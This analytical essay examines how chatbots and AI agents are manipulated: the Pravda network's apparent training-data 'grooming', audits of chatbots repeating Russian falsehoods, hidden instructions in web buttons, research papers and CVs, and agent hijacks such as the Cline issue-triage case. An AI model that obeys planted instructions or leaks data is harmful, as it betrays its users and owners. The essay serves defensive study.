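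Changing a model's factual answers through its training data is probably harder than planting a backdoor, which Souly and colleagues did with 250 documents. A backdoor's trigger phrase rarely appears in ordinary text, whereas a great deal of accurate reporting contradicts a false story about Ukraine.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Russian influencers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, traced the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

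The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, which rates news sites. Few people read them. The main English-language site averages 955 visitors a month and the network's Telegram channels average 43 followers, according to Daly's *Researchers Reveal How Russia’s Propaganda Network “Infects” Leading AI Chatbots*.

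This mismatch led the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, to suggest in February 2025 that the sites were meant for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, also expressed this intent in January 2025, when he told a meeting there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But he also said that he could do more with funding, so he had a reason to exaggerate. The sites' operators might equally have wanted to rank highly in ordinary search engines or to impress whoever pays them.

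DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors regularly used Pravda sites as sources. Developers often train models on Wikipedia, so a claim from these sites could enter the training data even if a developer had blocked the sites themselves.

### A third of answers or a twentieth

Sadeghi and Blachez's audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard asked about each claim as a neutral user, as a user who already assumed it was true, and as a propagandist who wanted help spreading it. Of the 450 answers, 33.5 per cent repeated the false claim, 48.2 per cent debunked it and the rest were inconclusive.

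The audit is better evidence that chatbots repeated the claims than that the Pravda network caused them to. About 151 answers repeated a claim, but only 56 linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those refuted the claim. At least 95 answers therefore repeated a claim without linking to the network. Since the network mostly copies other sources, the chatbots may have found those claims elsewhere.

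*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a reply in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported much lower figures. In April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5 per cent supported the false claim and 8 per cent cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

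Alyukov and colleagues blamed chatbots' citations of Pravda on data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Each question received 32 answers. Three questions concerned widely covered claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and none of their 96 answers cited Pravda. Five questions matched obscure details in Pravda stories, and 20 of their 160 answers cited it. The other 14 citations appeared in answers to five questions borrowed from NewsGuard.

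Data voids can explain when a chatbot cites Pravda, but they do not rule out a deliberate campaign. Anyone who publishes 10,000 articles a day on every subject will fill many voids, intentionally or not. Alyukov and colleagues considered whether Pravda was targeting voids deliberately, but thought that such a campaign would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies almost everything. Their argument about motive is reasonable, but the motive makes no difference to a user who gets a false answer.

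The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 10 per cent of its answers to neutral questions, 30 per cent to leading questions and 60 per cent to propagandists. An audit with equal numbers of each would report 33 per cent, and one with only neutral questions 10 per cent. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the harder prompts by saying that real users include people with an agenda. This is true, but a propagandist who gets help with a false article has not been deceived.

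The choice of chatbots also affects the measured rate. Gemini produced about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims in Alyukov and colleagues' study, so leaving it out would have roughly halved the rate. NewsGuard also argues that later tests find fewer errors because fact-checks have appeared in the meantime, but this can explain only part of the difference, since some of the claims in its own audit dated from 2022. Outsiders can't establish why the results differ because NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its coding rules.

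### The 2026 audits

Audits from 2026 give figures from under 10 to about 70 per cent. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports the lowest, based on nearly 90,000 answers from five models. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) reports the highest. Two others fall in between: a study by the British think tank Demos, described in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), and a test with NewsGuard for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

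| Audit | Questions | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000, generated from Russian propaganda and news about Ukraine | Agreed with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien | Prompts in three languages on 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation | Endorsed the material or treated it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR | 30, about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran | Did not fully debunk the claim | About 25% |
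| GDI | Questions on topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | About 70% |

GDI's figure is high partly because it counts answers that warned the user. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude replied that Russia's defence ministry said so, that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI's definitions count an answer like this as repeating the claim. Claude presented claims as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated them, or about 20 per cent of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48 per cent and about 34 per cent. GDI also chose its topics because they lacked reliable coverage, so its figures describe the worst case.

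A single answer per question can also mislead. Mistral answered the Volnoye question eight times, and its answers ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. Greene and Shapiro collected about three answers per question from each model, and they asked so many questions that a few odd cases affect their average much less. They found even lower rates for ordinary questions about Ukraine. No model was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

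The age and size of a model can also affect the result. Nilsson-Julien reports that Demos tested GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI said it had offered only to developers and had since retired. The language of the question also affected the results in other audits. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33 per cent of the time in Mandarin and 24 per cent in English.

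The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, counted citations and found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57 per cent of answers (FDD, 2026). However, it included Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency among the sources, and its researchers ended every prompt by asking for citations. An answer can also cite a state broadcaster accurately or in order to contradict it.

NPR's reporters also checked the first page of ordinary search results. Chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the search results did, while the AI summaries above those results left them unchallenged more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those they addressed. A person who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore be slightly harder to deceive.

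### A false accusation during early voting

Chatbots are most likely to repeat a new falsehood in its first hours, before anyone has published a rebuttal. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblower videos. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

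In this case a hostile campaign produced the falsehood and widely used AI services passed it on. It is unclear whether the group was aiming at chatbots, since the video was also an ordinary social-media hoax with more than 850,000 views in its first day. Nobody knows how many voters asked a chatbot about it, and no published evidence shows that the chatbots' answers changed a vote.

### Commercial manipulation

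Companies have a reason to influence AI answers, because a recommendation can bring them customers. According to Miller's *AI Manipulation*, more than 50 firms now sell generative engine optimisation, which means getting a client's material into AI answers. Much of this is ordinary marketing, such as writing clearer product pages. Miller, who worked on the Demos study, warns that a state could use the same techniques, but does not accuse these firms of serving states.

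Demos also argued that Russian operators had surrounded their articles with technical details that made the articles more visible to AI services. Flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts the finding that chatbots go along with made-up stories 16.6 per cent of the time, but objects that this doesn't show deliberate rigging. The objection is fair for that figure, because chatbots might cite the articles just as often if they were the only pages about an invented event.

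Some companies have planted instructions for AI assistants in the "summarise with AI" buttons on web pages. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 60 days. Besides the request for a summary, the prompts included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant that stored this instruction could favour the company in later conversations.

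### Hidden instructions for reviewers and recruiters

Individuals also use hidden instructions to influence AI systems that rank or judge them. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers from 14 institutions, telling AI reviewers to give a favourable review. The text was white or too small for a person to notice. One author defended the instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI.

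Job applicants hide text in their CVs for similar reasons. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the recruitment firm ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 10 per cent of the CVs it scanned with AI. Greenhouse, which makes hiring software, put the share of CVs with such tricks at about 1 per cent. The firms may have counted different things, and both could count only the attempts they caught.

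Researchers and journalists have shown that hidden text can manipulate deployed AI products. In December 2024 The Guardian built a fake product page with negative reviews and hidden instructions, and ChatGPT's search tool gave the product an entirely positive assessment. In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed that a single e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it knew of no affected customers. Neither demonstration shows that anyone had exploited these weaknesses in an actual attack.

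### Agents that deal with other agents

There is less public evidence about agents that deceive other agents. In 2025 Microsoft researchers simulated a market in which buyers' agents decided what to buy from sellers' agents, using imaginary money. Planted instructions diverted all the payments of buyers' agents that used some models, including GPT-4o, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them.

A public example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) used public data to study political propaganda on the site and, by design, did not identify the people behind the accounts, so it is unclear whether a post came from a campaign, a joker or an agent acting on its own. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents and that people could post while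 posing as agents. Propaganda on such a site would affect a decision only if an agent used a claim from the site in work for its owner.

### Changed answers and changed decisions

The propaganda audits all examined only how chatbots answered the auditors' own questions. To find out whether false answers changed people's decisions, researchers would have to follow users afterwards and compare them with similar people who had received true answers.

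The clearest case of an attacker changing an AI agent's actions involves software rather than propaganda. Cline, a popular coding assistant, had been using an AI agent to sort problem reports from the public. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered that text planted in a report's title could take over that agent. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed a separate AI agent on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. Khan said that an attacker had copied the method he discovered to steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

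According to Khan, text from a stranger made a deployed agent do something its owners did not want, and real computers were affected. The attack worked because the agent could run commands as well as read reports. It used planted instructions and made no false statement about the world. No comparable public case shows a state's false story changing a decision made by an AI agent or by a person it advised. Such a case would be hard to detect because voters and recruiters seldom record which answer led to their decision.

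### What providers have done

Providers can remove known propaganda sites from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual European model whose developers filtered out the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had done this. A chatbot built on the model could still find the same claims in a live search.

Blocking sites from live search has had mixed results. The Decoder reported that after March 2025 Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly but began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. When GDI tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one of 34 with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, although the test was too small to rule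 out a modest effect. The same claims are usually available on sites not yet on a blocklist.

Companies also correct individual failures. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. This addresses the queries in the audit but is little evidence of how Bing will handle the next false claim. In September 2026, Google and Microsoft both announced safeguards for the US midterm elections. A month later, their chatbots repeated the accusation against Talarico.

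Chatbots could protect users from false answers by refusing more often. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that by 2025 they answered all of NewsGuard's prompts, and that NewsGuard thought this loss of caution had made them more likely to spread falsehoods during breaking news. But refusals also deny users true answers, which the audits suggest are now more common.

Better sources seem to help, but they take time to appear. The British fact-checker Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months and found that some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing its articles. To cover the hours before a fact-check exists, the Council on Foreign Relations article urges AI companies to make chatbots warn users when information is scarce or comes from few sources. Such a warning works only if someone reads it, so it would do little to restrain an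 agent that acts alone.
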